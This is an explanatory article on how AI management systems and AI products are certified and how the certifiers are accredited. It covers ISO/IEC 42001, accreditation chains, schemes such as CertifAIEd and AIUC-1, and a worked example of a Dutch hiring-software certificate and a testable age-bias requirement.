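# Certifying AI systems and accrediting AI assessors: what each attests and how they differ

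## What certification and accreditation are

Certification is an independent assessor's formal statement that a product, a process, an organisation's way of working or a person meets written requirements. Accreditation is a formal statement that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a specified kind of work. Both practices developed around manufactured goods and laboratories before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build or use AI now apply for certificates too, and the firms that issue those certificates apply for accreditation.

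Certification and accreditation are easy to confuse because both result in a document with a logo and the number of an international standard on it. The accreditation body examines the assessor, and the assessor may have examined the company's procedures without testing the software. A buyer who sees "accredited certification" on a sales page can come away believing that an official body has examined the AI, when often none has.

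### A worked chain

Veldkamp, an invented company in Utrecht, sells software that ranks job applications. A large customer wants evidence that Veldkamp manages its AI responsibly, so Veldkamp applies for certification against ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes this as the first international standard for an AI management system. A management system is the set of policies, roles, controls and records an organisation uses to run an activity, in this case developing AI.

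Veldkamp hires Norcert, an invented certification body. Norcert's auditors read the company's policies and records, talk to staff, and compare what they find with the clauses of the standard. If the result is good enough, Norcert issues a certificate attesting that Veldkamp's management system, within a stated scope, meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not attest that the ranking software is accurate or fair. Norcert then repeats its checks at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, defines suspension and withdrawal as acts of the body that issued the statement, here Norcert.

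The Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), which is real, would assess Norcert, while Norcert would assess Veldkamp's conformity. The RvA's assessors would use ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). The RvA attests Norcert's competence, impartiality and consistency in that activity alone. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), which governs accreditation in the member states, the RvA must restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation if Norcert loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations, and the Netherlands must give Norcert a way to appeal. Withdrawal would not in itself revoke Veldkamp's certificate, which Norcert issued, but the certificate would then be from an unaccredited body.

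The RvA and its British counterpart, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), have both accredited the standards company BSI to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025).

Other accreditation bodies do most of the checking on the RvA. The European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) is an association with 47 members, 44 of which have signed its Multilateral Agreement, a promise to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A body qualifies for the agreement through peer evaluation, which EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026) describes. A team from other countries' accreditation bodies reviews documents, visits the office, and observes the body's assessors at work. The team evaluates the body against the Regulation and ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. A task force then studies the team's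 report, and a council on which all the signatories vote decides. EA re-evaluated the RvA in 2025 and, in the first half of 2026, confirmed it as a signatory for fields including management system certification (EA, 2026). Full re-evaluations normally take place every four years, according to EA's *Decision by the MAC for DPA and TUNAC*, a ruling on the Albanian and Tunisian bodies.

The same council can withdraw signatory status but rarely does. Evaluation teams reported 106 non-conformities in the 17 evaluations of 2025, about six each, while EA counts one suspension in 2021 and none in the four years after. These totals could mean either that accreditation bodies fix their faults promptly or that peers are slow to punish peers. EA can also act on membership, which is separate from the agreement. EA (2026) records the suspension of San Marino's accreditation service, which had stopped meeting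 the membership requirements. In the Netherlands, the government must also monitor the RvA and ensure that any failings are corrected.

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) sits above EA. On 1 January 2026 it replaced two older worldwide bodies, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter from Global ACI to regulators, explains that Global ACI now runs a single worldwide recognition arrangement. Global ACI evaluates the regional groups and had scheduled EA's re-evaluation for the second half of 2026. The regional groups lend each other evaluators for these reviews, and EA has supplied them for the African, Asia-Pacific, inter-American and southern African groups. The chain therefore ends with peers evaluating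 one another rather than with a single top examiner, and governments monitor parts of this process.

MacCoon's *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI* describes a pilot in which the Standards Council of Canada, the national accreditation body, worked with the accounting firm EY, which assessed the bank ATB Financial. The assessment criteria were a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

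### The basic terms

Conformity assessment is the broader term that covers both certification and accreditation. ISO defines it as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The European Union's Regulation defines it as the process of demonstrating *whether* they have been fulfilled, which is the better wording because an assessment can find that they have not. ISO acknowledges this in a note to its definition.

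ISO sorts assessments by who carries them out:

- A first-party assessment comes from whoever provides the object or is the object. Veldkamp auditing itself is the plain case, but a hired consultant who audits Veldkamp on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.
- A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the object, such as the customer sending its own auditors. ISO puts regulators acting for consumers here as well, which may surprise readers who think of a regulator as the neutral outsider.
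- A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Norcert is one.

Conformity assessment uses several methods. Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. For example, an engineer runs the ranking software on a thousand sample applications and records the error rate. Inspection examines a thing and determines whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. An expert might read the software's technical file and judge whether a recruiter could realistically overrule the ranking. An audit gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far requirements fixed beforehand are met. In ISO's vocabulary, validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true.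 AI developers also use "validation" for a step in building a model, but that step is not a conformity assessment in the sense used here.

These methods only produce evidence. Someone must then review it, decide, and issue a statement, which ISO calls an attestation. A first-party attestation is a declaration. A third-party attestation is a certification, unless its object is an assessor, in which case it is an accreditation. Second-party attestation has no name of its own. The distinction matters for products sold in Europe with the CE marking. Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the marking, and by doing so the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's conformity, but many shoppers read it as an official approval. ISO adds that no attestation is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

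The ISO/IEC 17000 series has a separate standard for each kind of assessor. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, arranges the whole structure in five levels. Level 1 is ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. Level 2 covers the activities, such as testing or certification. Level 3 is the general standard for assessors doing that activity, and level 4 is any additions for a particular field, such as ISO/IEC 42006. Level 5 covers the requirements that the assessed product or organisation must meet. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS, matches the assessors' standards to the parts of an AI product, and the table follows their matching.

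| Standard | Whose work it governs | What that assessor can examine in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Bodies certifying management systems | The organisation that provides or uses the AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies certifying products, processes and services | The AI system with all its components |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Datasets, models, software, hardware |
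| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Datasets, models, software, hardware |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation and verification bodies | Models |

Another standard, ISO/IEC 17024, covers bodies that certify people. The inspection standard has a new edition, published on 31 March 2026 with a three-year transition, so accreditations to both versions will be in use for some time.

### Designation, notification, registration and licensing

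An accredited assessor may have no legal powers. Those come from designation, a public authority's decision that a named assessor may act in a defined legal role, and an accredited assessor may go years without being designated. A member state can rely on accreditation when it designates an assessor, but the European Union's Regulation also lets it designate one that is not accredited, provided it sends the Commission and the other member states documents that let them verify the assessor's competence.

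After designation, the state notifies the Commission and the other member states of the assessors it has chosen. This step is called notification, and it makes the assessors "notified bodies". EU product law, including the AI Act, requires assessment by one of these outside bodies in certain cases.

Registration is an entry on an official list. Some registers require a test of competence, while others are open to anyone who fills in the form, so registration alone is little evidence of competence. IAF CertSearch is a different kind of list, a database of certification and accreditation decisions made by other bodies. ISO recommends it for checking whether a certificate and the accreditation behind it are valid.

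Certification bodies often need no licence to operate. India's accreditation board, NABCB, noted in its *Guidance on selection of CB* (2018) that no regulations then governed certification bodies in the country. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves each body to decide whether to seek accreditation. Where no law requires either, a firm can issue AI certificates without a licence or accreditation.

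### What accreditation is evidence of

Suppose Norcert, an accredited certification body, audits Veldkamp's management system and refuses to certify it. The refusal is consistent with Norcert's accreditation, which is a judgement that Norcert can tell a conforming management system from a non-conforming one. A body with that skill will sometimes refuse a certificate, and one that never did would deserve more suspicion.

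If a small, unaccredited firm with excellent auditors examines Veldkamp and issues a certificate, that certificate may be sound. IAF's *Why Use Accredited Management Systems CB* (2021) points out that accreditation is voluntary in many countries and that lacking it does not by itself make a certification body disreputable, and ISO gives the same advice. But without accreditation to rely on, the customer has to find out for itself whether the auditors are qualified, what method they followed and who pays them.

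Kuch and Kirmes take a narrower view, citing ISO/IEC 17000 for the claim that only an accredited third party may certify. However, the definition in that standard requires a third party and does not mention accreditation. Much of the market and many purchasing contracts do use "certification" in this narrower sense, so a contract should state which meaning applies.

Accreditation does not guarantee good work either, and accreditation bodies do suspend organisations or withdraw their accreditation. UKAS's *Sanctions* lists 30 organisations under imposed total suspension in the first half of 2026 and 10 total withdrawals. Most of the suspended organisations were medical or testing laboratories, and four were certification bodies. Without the total number of accredited organisations, these counts cannot show how common bad work is, but they do show that an accreditation checked last year may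 no longer be in force.

An accreditation also covers a specific activity. If Norcert is accredited to certify food safety management, that is not evidence of skill with AI. Global ACI offers regulators and purchasers a model clause specifying accreditation by a signatory of its arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A hurried drafter is most likely to omit that quoted phrase. Even with the right scope, an accreditation is evidence only about Norcert, not about Veldkamp's ranking software or any other AI system.

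### Why trade rules favour a shared system

If Veldkamp wants to sell in ten countries and each insists on its own assessors, it pays for ten assessments of the same thing. A government can use such a requirement to protect local firms without imposing a tariff. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members should therefore accept one another's assessment results where they can, and accreditation against international guides counts as a sign that a foreign assessor is competent. Kuch and Kirmes conclude that assessors' methods have to be objective, reproducible and comparable, because otherwise a foreign authority has no reason to rely on the results.

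A shared system also takes less work to run than many separate deals. If every pair of the 44 signatories of the European agreement had to vet each other, they would need 946 bilateral arrangements. With peer evaluation, each body goes through one review that all the others accept.

In the European Union, national authorities are legally required to recognise accreditation certificates from any national accreditation body that has passed peer evaluation, along with the attestations of the assessors it accredited. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as private assessors overseen by a single public, non-profit accreditation body in each state. The Regulation bars these bodies from competing with one another or with the assessors they oversee, so an assessor must normally apply in its home country and cannot seek out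 a more lenient body elsewhere.

Worldwide recognition is looser and has two levels. According to IAF's *MLA Member List* (2025), recognition for a "main scope", such as management system certification in general, means that certificates are equally reliable, because the certification bodies all meet the same standard. Recognition for a "sub-scope" means that the certificates are equivalent, because the certified organisations or products also meet the same standard. APAC (2026), the accreditation group for the Asia-Pacific region, lists AI management systems among its recognised scopes as of September 2025. The sub-scopes that EA gained in 2025 and the first half of 2026 cover food, seafood, carbon footprints, compliance and anti-bribery, but not AI. Veldkamp's foreign buyers therefore have good grounds to trust Norcert as a certifier of management systems, but weaker grounds to treat its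 AI certificate as equivalent to one issued in, say, Singapore.

### Model, system and organisation

Veldkamp licenses the language model in its product from a larger developer. It adds a database of job descriptions, a scoring rule and an interface for recruiters, then sells the result to a hospital.

The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. The AI system is the model together with the data, software and hardware around it, set up for some purpose. The organisation is the company or public body that builds or uses the system. There may be several, such as the model's developer, Veldkamp and the hospital. Any of them could seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, which is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

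Evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others. The same model could be used in a chess tutor, where a bias against older applicants would do no harm. If the developer released a new version of the model, Veldkamp's system could start ranking people differently while Veldkamp's policies and certificate stayed the same. A careful company can also build a poor product. To know whether the software ranks nurses fairly, the hospital needs test results from the system as the hospital will use it, and Norcert's certificate contains none.

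## What an AI certificate covers and how to read it

Every certificate has an object, the thing the assessor compared with written requirements. In AI the object may be an organisation's management system, a whole AI system, one component such as a dataset or a model, or a person. Advertisements often show the standard and the logo but omit the object, so a buyer has to look for it on the certificate.

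The CEN-CENELEC technical report also lists designs and claims as possible objects of assessment. Veldkamp, for example, could ask an assessor to check only its claim that a recruiter can trace each ranking back to the lines of the CV that produced it. A good result would support only that claim about the software.

### What each object leaves open

The first two columns below follow Kuch and Kirmes's object-by-object matching, except in the row on persons, whose certification they mention only in passing.

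| Object | Assessment work | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Audit of its AI management system | How well any particular product performs |
| Dataset | Inspection or testing | What a model learns from the data, and whether the data resemble the buyer's own |
| Model | Inspection, testing or validation | How the model behaves inside a larger system, with real users |
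| User-facing software | Inspection or testing | Whether the output on the screen is right |
| Hardware | Inspection or testing | Nearly everything about the AI's decisions |
| Whole AI system | Product certification, with surveillance and monitoring | Other versions, other uses, and how the supplier handles failures |
| Person | Certification of persons | The quality of any system that the person builds or reviews |

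Inspecting or testing a component does not always lead to a certificate. Kuch and Kirmes treat it both as a standalone service and as part of product certification. A supplier may therefore call its training data "certified" when it has only a laboratory's report on the data. The report may still be more useful to a buyer than a certificate, because it should contain the measurements.

Some assessments cover a single property of a system. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes a standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, with a process for certifying them. A fairness certificate is not evidence that a system works well, though readers can easily take it that way. For example, software that sorted job applications at random would treat every age group alike but would be useless.

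### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO's standards for quality and information security. The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, assigns responsibilities and sets objectives. It assesses the risks of its AI and the AI's effects on people and society, runs the processes it has planned, audits itself, and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality, testing, information for users and dealings with suppliers. The organisation chooses the controls it needs to address its risks and records its reasons for including or omitting each one in a statement of applicability.

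Certification audits have two stages. In the first, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026), a practitioner's online guide, the auditors review documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they check whether the company does what its documents describe, including by looking at real models. The certificate runs for three years, with a partial check in each of the first two. Some companies pay for a preliminary evaluation, which DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* suggests as a way to find and correct faults before the official process begins. Readers therefore can't tell from a certificate how many faults there were at first.

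At Veldkamp, Norcert's auditor might pick the ranking software from the list of systems in scope. The auditor would ask for its impact assessment, the records of its training data, the test plan, the latest results and the name of whoever approved the release. If the impact assessment didn't mention job applicants, the auditor would record a non-conformity (a failure to meet a requirement). If Veldkamp had a sensible test plan and followed it, the auditor would move on to the next check.

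Suppose Veldkamp's plan requires applicants over 50 to reach the shortlist at least 60% as often as equally qualified younger ones. The latest release scores 63%, a manager has signed the result, and the records are complete. The auditor may question the reasoning behind the 60%, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with, so Veldkamp can pass. A hospital that buys the software expecting something close to equal treatment would consider 63% a failure.

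A certified company can sell a poor product mainly because it is free to set its own targets. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, found that early standards of this kind covered how organisations make and carry out decisions but did not specify whether the aim was safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group wanted governments to set the aims because it thought standards committees lacked the legitimacy to do so.

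Auditors also work from samples, so they may never open the file on the product that a given customer buys. A company can limit the scope to one office or product line, then display the certificate on the front page of its website. Even a company with a good management system can release a faulty version and not discover the fault for days. The system's value lies in finding and fixing such faults. One would expect certified companies to do both faster, but Kuch and Kirmes, who rate these certificates highly, offer no data comparing them with uncertified companies.

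Certification bodies do not always keep this distinction clear in their publicity. DEKRA's announcement *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* presents ISO/IEC 42001 certification as a way for customers to demonstrate "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", but it also describes, more accurately, an assessment of organisations' AI governance programmes. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited both DEKRA and DQS (2026) for this work. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from either can therefore be accredited, but it still certifies governance.

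### Is a management-system certificate the only trust anchor?

For complex "black-box" models, such as deep neural networks, Kuch and Kirmes conclude that management-system certificates are "the only trust anchor available", because nobody can reliably predict how such a model will behave by examining it. Scientists also haven't agreed on how to measure properties such as bias and robustness, or on what levels are acceptable, so two laboratories could test the same model and produce results that no one can compare. But an organisation can control the conditions in which the model runs, restrict its inputs and check its outputs, and an auditor can examine those controls. The certificate then partly makes up for the lack of a reliable test of the model itself.

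Veldkamp's certificate does not cover most of the controls in the argument, because the hospital is responsible for them. The hospital decides which jobs the software ranks applicants for, who reads the rankings and what happens to the applicants at the bottom. The argument would be stronger if the hospital held the certificate, or if Veldkamp ran the whole service on the hospital's behalf.

The word "only" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Kuch and Kirmes argue that product certification can already cope with very complex products, because it can combine inspections, audits, tests and monitoring, and that it needs no new general standard for AI. A test can also be informative without an agreed pass mark. If the hospital ran 1,000 old nursing applications through the software and found that qualified applicants over 50 landed in the bottom half twice as often as younger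 ones, it would have learned something it could not learn from any audit of Veldkamp's procedures. The missing measures weaken management systems too. Veldkamp cannot monitor bias without some way of measuring it, and if it checks a poor measure every week, an auditor will find a well-run process that reveals little about bias.

A test shows how a system behaved on the day it was tested, and only an organisation can notice that the system has since changed and respond.

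A later article by Jacobs and colleagues, including Kuch and Kirmes, supports this more modest position. They write in their own name, not necessarily reflecting the views of DAkkS, and argue that assessors must examine both the AI system and the organisation behind it. Examining only the product is inconclusive when the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to predict, while examining only the organisation leaves the product's own faults unexamined. They also consider surveillance necessary while the system is in use, because assessors can only tell over time whether a company follows its written procedures and whether a changing system still meets the requirements. They are writing about European law on high-risk AI, but their reasoning does not depend on that law.

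They also conclude that a body accredited only to ISO/IEC 17021-1, as Norcert is, has not shown that it can assess technical systems.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give a different reason for assessing the organisation, focusing on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. They warn auditors against "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about a part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's flagship product and miss a riskier internal model. The company might change a filter or give the model access to a new tool after testing, so that the same model carries different risks from the ones tested. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window goes on to run long chains of actions through other software. The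 public product may also be well defended while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

Their remedy is to audit the company as a whole, which is closer to an argument against ISO/IEC 42001 than for it. Their auditors would study the models, the surrounding systems, the computing hardware and the company's governance, with access to unpublished information. An auditor who checked only whether the company had suitable procedures would make another abstraction error by treating governance as the whole company.

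Some of the authors work for organisations that carry out or sell AI assessments, so they have an interest in larger audits. The errors they describe are still real, though some matter more than others to a small buyer. A hospital that licenses one product from Veldkamp has little reason to investigate Veldkamp's other products, but strong reason to ask whether the assessor tested the same version, with the same settings, that will rank its nurses.

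### The draft ISO/IEC 42007

A certificate for an AI system needs a scheme, a set of rules that fixes the requirements, the methods, the decision and the follow-up. Kuch and Kirmes name the lack of such schemes as one of the main gaps in AI certification, and Kuch now manages the project to write international guidance for them, ISO/IEC 42007. The guidance, which ISO lists as a Draft International Standard, will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, the general guidance on certification schemes. Public comment closed on 3 November 2026, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), the entry for the draft from DIN, the German standards institute. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

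An early working draft of ISO/IEC 42007, *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), shows the general approach, though the committee may have changed details since. The draft gives guidance to people who design schemes and sets no binding requirements, so no one can sensibly certify an AI system "to ISO/IEC 42007". A supplier who advertises such a certificate has misunderstood the document or hopes the buyer will misunderstand it.

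The draft calls for the scheme owner to ensure that the AI system is identified precisely before any assessment begins. That means recording its objectives, intended use, inputs and outputs, the components and life-cycle stages to be assessed, and the properties at issue. The draft lists 25 properties to choose from, including accuracy, fairness, privacy, robustness and security. The drafters expected most schemes to start with a small number, since assessing all 25 would take far too long. A system described as certified could therefore have been assessed on only two of the 25 properties.

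An annex lists what a certificate can state:

- a unique certificate number, the name of the scheme and the name of its owner;
- the requirements that the system meets, with their dates of publication;
- the name and unique identification of the AI system;
- its purpose, intended users and intended uses and, where relevant, the uses for which it is not intended;
- the provider, the issuing organisation and the person who signs;
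- the dates of issue and expiry, and the deadline for any further check;
- the bodies that did the assessment work, and whether they hold accreditation.

A certificate with all of this information would be far better than a logo. However, the list is optional and has no place for measured results, so a buyer could learn that the system met the accuracy requirement without learning how accurate it is. Under another passage of the draft, the certificate should name the life-cycle stages that the assessor examined, but the annex omits them. It should include them, because a test before release and an assessment in daily use support different conclusions. The drafters had also not decided how large an update must be to require a new assessment.

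Commenters on the draft also disagreed about "joint certification", which combines a product certificate for the AI system with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the organisation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group had recommended making such combinations possible, and some commenters considered them the strongest option. Others replied that many product schemes already include a check of the manufacturer's management system, so the new name would only confuse buyers. A third group opposed relying on management systems at all, because the organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment. Others thought the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence.

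The third group's objection is a good one against a management-system certificate alone. It has less force against a joint scheme, where the scheme owner can set the product's pass marks and the audit covers what happens afterwards. Under such a scheme, Veldkamp in the earlier example could no longer choose its own pass mark of 60%.

### Product and agent schemes in use

Some schemes for AI products are already available, and they differ in how closely anyone examines the product. IEEE, the international engineers' association, runs CertifAIEd, in which authorised assessors evaluate an AI system against ethical criteria covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. If the result is good enough, the applicant may use the CertifAIEd mark. IEEE names the City of Vienna as the first city to earn it.

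IEEE sells CertifAIEd as product certification, but it also describes what is certified as "ethics governance" during the system's design and implementation. A buyer should therefore ask how much of the evidence came from running the software and how much from reading about how its makers worked. IEEE authorises the assessors as the scheme's owner, which is not the same as accreditation. A buyer who needs an accredited certificate should ask the issuer to show an accreditation that names CertifAIEd.

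Buyers may also see a second logo. A person who passes two IEEE courses can apply for a licence to review AI products and use the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE calls this a basic review and states that it does not meet the requirements of CertifAIEd certification. The two marks differ by only a few words, so a buyer in a hurry could easily confuse them.

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are systems that act through other software, for example by issuing a refund or changing a customer's record. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for such agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's independent analysis, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. An auditor collects the evidence and writes the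 report, while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate.

The testing goes well beyond what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit requires. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that the auditor reviews the agent's production code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make it misbehave. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a company that sells customer-service agents, the certificate lasts 12 months, provided that testing takes place at least every three months. Sensiba and Fin have commercial reasons to praise the scheme, but these are checkable facts about its rules, and a buyer can ask to see the test results.

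AIUC-1 still has weaknesses. Zeltser notes that it does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit and with which tools and data flows. In the Safety and Society areas, a supplier can satisfy some controls with documents alone.

AIUC-1 is not accredited in the ordinary sense either, because AIUC approves the scheme's auditors itself. This is easy to miss because the word "accreditation" is still used, as in Sensiba's announcement of "provisional AIUC-1 auditor accreditation". Schellman, the first firm to audit against AIUC-1, is accredited by ANAB, but for ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lets certified companies add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry, which makes the certificate easier to find but involves no new assessment.

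An AI certificate is also separate from legal approval. According to an announcement on PresseBox, TÜV SÜD's certificate for AI products neither replaces the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity nor entitles the manufacturer to affix the CE mark. More certificates should include a statement like this.

### Reading a certificate line by line

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 Veldkamp sends the hospital a second certificate from Norcert, this time for the ranking software. The hospital wants to use the software to rank applications from nurses.

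| Line | What the certificate states | What the hospital should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Veldkamp Rank: language model, scoring rule and recruiter interface | The object is a whole AI system. Veldkamp's management is outside it. |
| Version | 4.2 | The hospital needs to know which version it would receive. |
| Intended use | Ranking Dutch-language applications for office jobs, with a recruiter reading every application | Nursing jobs fall outside the certificate. |
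| Standard | Norcert AI Product Scheme, 2026 edition, parts on accuracy and on equal treatment by age and sex | Norcert wrote the requirements, so the hospital has to read the pass marks for itself. |
| Scope | Tests on 4,000 past applications and inspection of the technical file, before release | None of the evidence comes from daily use. |
| Exclusions | Data security; scoring rules written by customers | The certificate offers no evidence on either. |
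| Dates | Issued 1 June 2026; expires 31 May 2027; next check due by 30 November 2026 | The check should be complete. The hospital should ask for the outcome. |
| Issuer | Norcert, which also ran the tests | One firm wrote the rules, did the testing and made the decision. |
| Accreditation | "Norcert is an accredited certification body (ISO/IEC 17021-1)" | The accreditation is for certifying management systems, so it does not cover this certificate. |

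This certificate is accurate and would be useful to a Dutch insurance company hiring clerks, but the line on intended use is almost enough to show that it doesn't cover the hospital's use. The software might rank nurses well, but applications for nursing jobs list diplomas, registrations and night shifts that may rarely appear in the 4,000 applications Norcert used. The intended use also requires a recruiter to read every application. If the hospital bought the software so that its recruiters could skip the lowest-ranked half, it would be outside the intended use even when hiring clerks.

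Veldkamp now supplies version 4.3, which has a newer language model, and the certificate may not cover it. That depends on Norcert's scheme rules on updates, and the hospital should get the answer from Norcert in writing rather than rely on a salesperson's assurance that the changes were minor.

The line on accreditation is the most likely to mislead. Norcert is accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which does not cover product certification. That falls under ISO/IEC 17065. The hospital can confirm this by looking up Norcert's accredited activities with the Dutch accreditation body. Norcert may still have done the tests well, but the hospital has no outside evidence that it did.

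Veldkamp also holds its accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The next table compares the hospital's safety questions with both documents, assuming the ranking software is within the scope of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

| The hospital's question | Does the product certificate answer it? | Does the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software meet a stated accuracy requirement? | Yes, for version 4.2 and office jobs | No |
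| Does it treat older nurses fairly? | No | No |
| Are applicants' data secure? | No, an exclusion | No, though Veldkamp must have a process for dealing with its AI risks |
| Would anyone notice if the rankings got worse? | In part, through Norcert's later checks | In part, because Veldkamp must monitor its systems |
| Does someone at Veldkamp have the job of correcting faults? | No | Yes |
| Will the hospital's recruiters overrule a bad ranking? | No, it assumes that they read every application | No |
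| Has an accreditation body checked that Norcert can do this kind of assessment? | No | Yes |
| May the hospital lawfully use the software? | No | No |

Neither certificate covers the question about older nurses, which is probably the one that matters most to the hospital. The hospital could ask Norcert to extend the product certificate to nursing jobs, which would require new tests and probably take some months. Before signing, it could also run version 4.3 on its own past applications and compare the rankings with the decisions of experienced recruiters who have not seen those rankings.

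## Writing requirements that a test can settle

Before Norcert could extend Veldkamp's product certificate to nursing jobs, it would have to decide what treating older nurses fairly means. A requirement that "the software shall be fair" is too vague to test. Two competent testers could run the same software on the same applications, get identical rankings and still disagree about whether it had passed. Requirements that software be "safe" or "robust" have the same problem.

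ISO/IEC's 2024 guidance on certification schemes was expected to leave out any property that nobody could describe in a measurable and assessable way, because no one could assess it. That is sensible, but someone still has to describe the remaining properties in those terms.

### From "fair" to pass or fail

A usable requirement has six parts. The hazard is the harm that the scheme should prevent, and the property is the feature of the system relevant to that harm. The measure expresses the property as a number, and the threshold is the worst acceptable value. The method specifies how the tester obtains the number. The decision rule specifies how to treat uncertain results, which include every result based on a sample.

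| Part | What Norcert might write for age bias |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Qualified nurses over 50 lose interviews because of their age |
| Property | Equal treatment of qualified applicants, whatever their age |
| Measure | The shortlisting rate of qualified nurses over 50, divided by the rate of qualified younger nurses |
| Threshold | At least 0.90 |
| Method | Run version 4.3, with the hospital's settings, on 1,000 past applications from each age group, all from nurses whom two recruiters judged qualified without seeing their ages |
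| Decision rule | Pass only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the ratio is at least 0.90 |

The word "qualified" in the measure matters. Suppose 60% of the older applicants are qualified but only 40% of the younger ones. Perfect software would shortlist exactly those people, so it would shortlist older applicants at one and a half times the rate of younger ones. If the measure required equal rates among all applicants, the perfect software would fail, and a version that equalized the rates by rejecting qualified older nurses would pass.

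The threshold depends on how much unequal treatment people will tolerate, which experiments cannot determine. For this reason, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group wanted governments to set such aims. American enforcement agencies use four-fifths, or 0.80, as a rule of thumb for hiring, while Veldkamp's test plan used 0.60.

The decision rule can reverse the outcome. Suppose the software shortlists 300 of the 1,000 younger nurses and 276 of the 1,000 older ones. The ratio is 0.92, which is above the threshold. But with samples of this size, the lower 95% bound is about 0.82, which is below the threshold, so the software fails. It would pass if Norcert compared the threshold with the measured ratio alone, or if it kept the stricter rule but set the threshold at 0.80.

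Under the strict rule, Norcert would need about 28,000 applications from each group to show with 95% confidence that a ratio measured at 0.92 is really above 0.90. That is far more than most hospitals have. A scheme owner who can't get that many has to accept a lower threshold or more risk of a wrong pass, and should tell the buyer which.

### Where the standards run out

Scheme owners can choose from many methods. Agarwal and Nene list ISO/IEC TS 4213 for measuring classification accuracy, ISO/IEC 24029-2 for the robustness of neural networks, and IEEE 3129 for the robustness of image recognition. As part of *certAInty*, a Swiss project to build a certification scheme, Denzel, Forster and colleagues (2025) analysed 38 standards and identified 95 techniques for measuring properties such as robustness and explainability. Keeping track of so many methods takes substantial work. *AI Assessment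 in Practice* describes a scheme that its developers run partly through Jira, a program for managing requirements.

Thresholds are much scarcer. Agarwal and Nene expect a standard procedure to check a system against "established benchmarks", but there is no agreed benchmark for age bias in hiring nurses. The EU AI Act doesn't supply one either. It requires high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness.

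Harmonised standards are supposed to make such phrases precise. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write them, then publishes a reference to each finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports that the joint CEN and CENELEC committee writing the AI standards missed its original deadline and that the set was still incomplete in early 2026.

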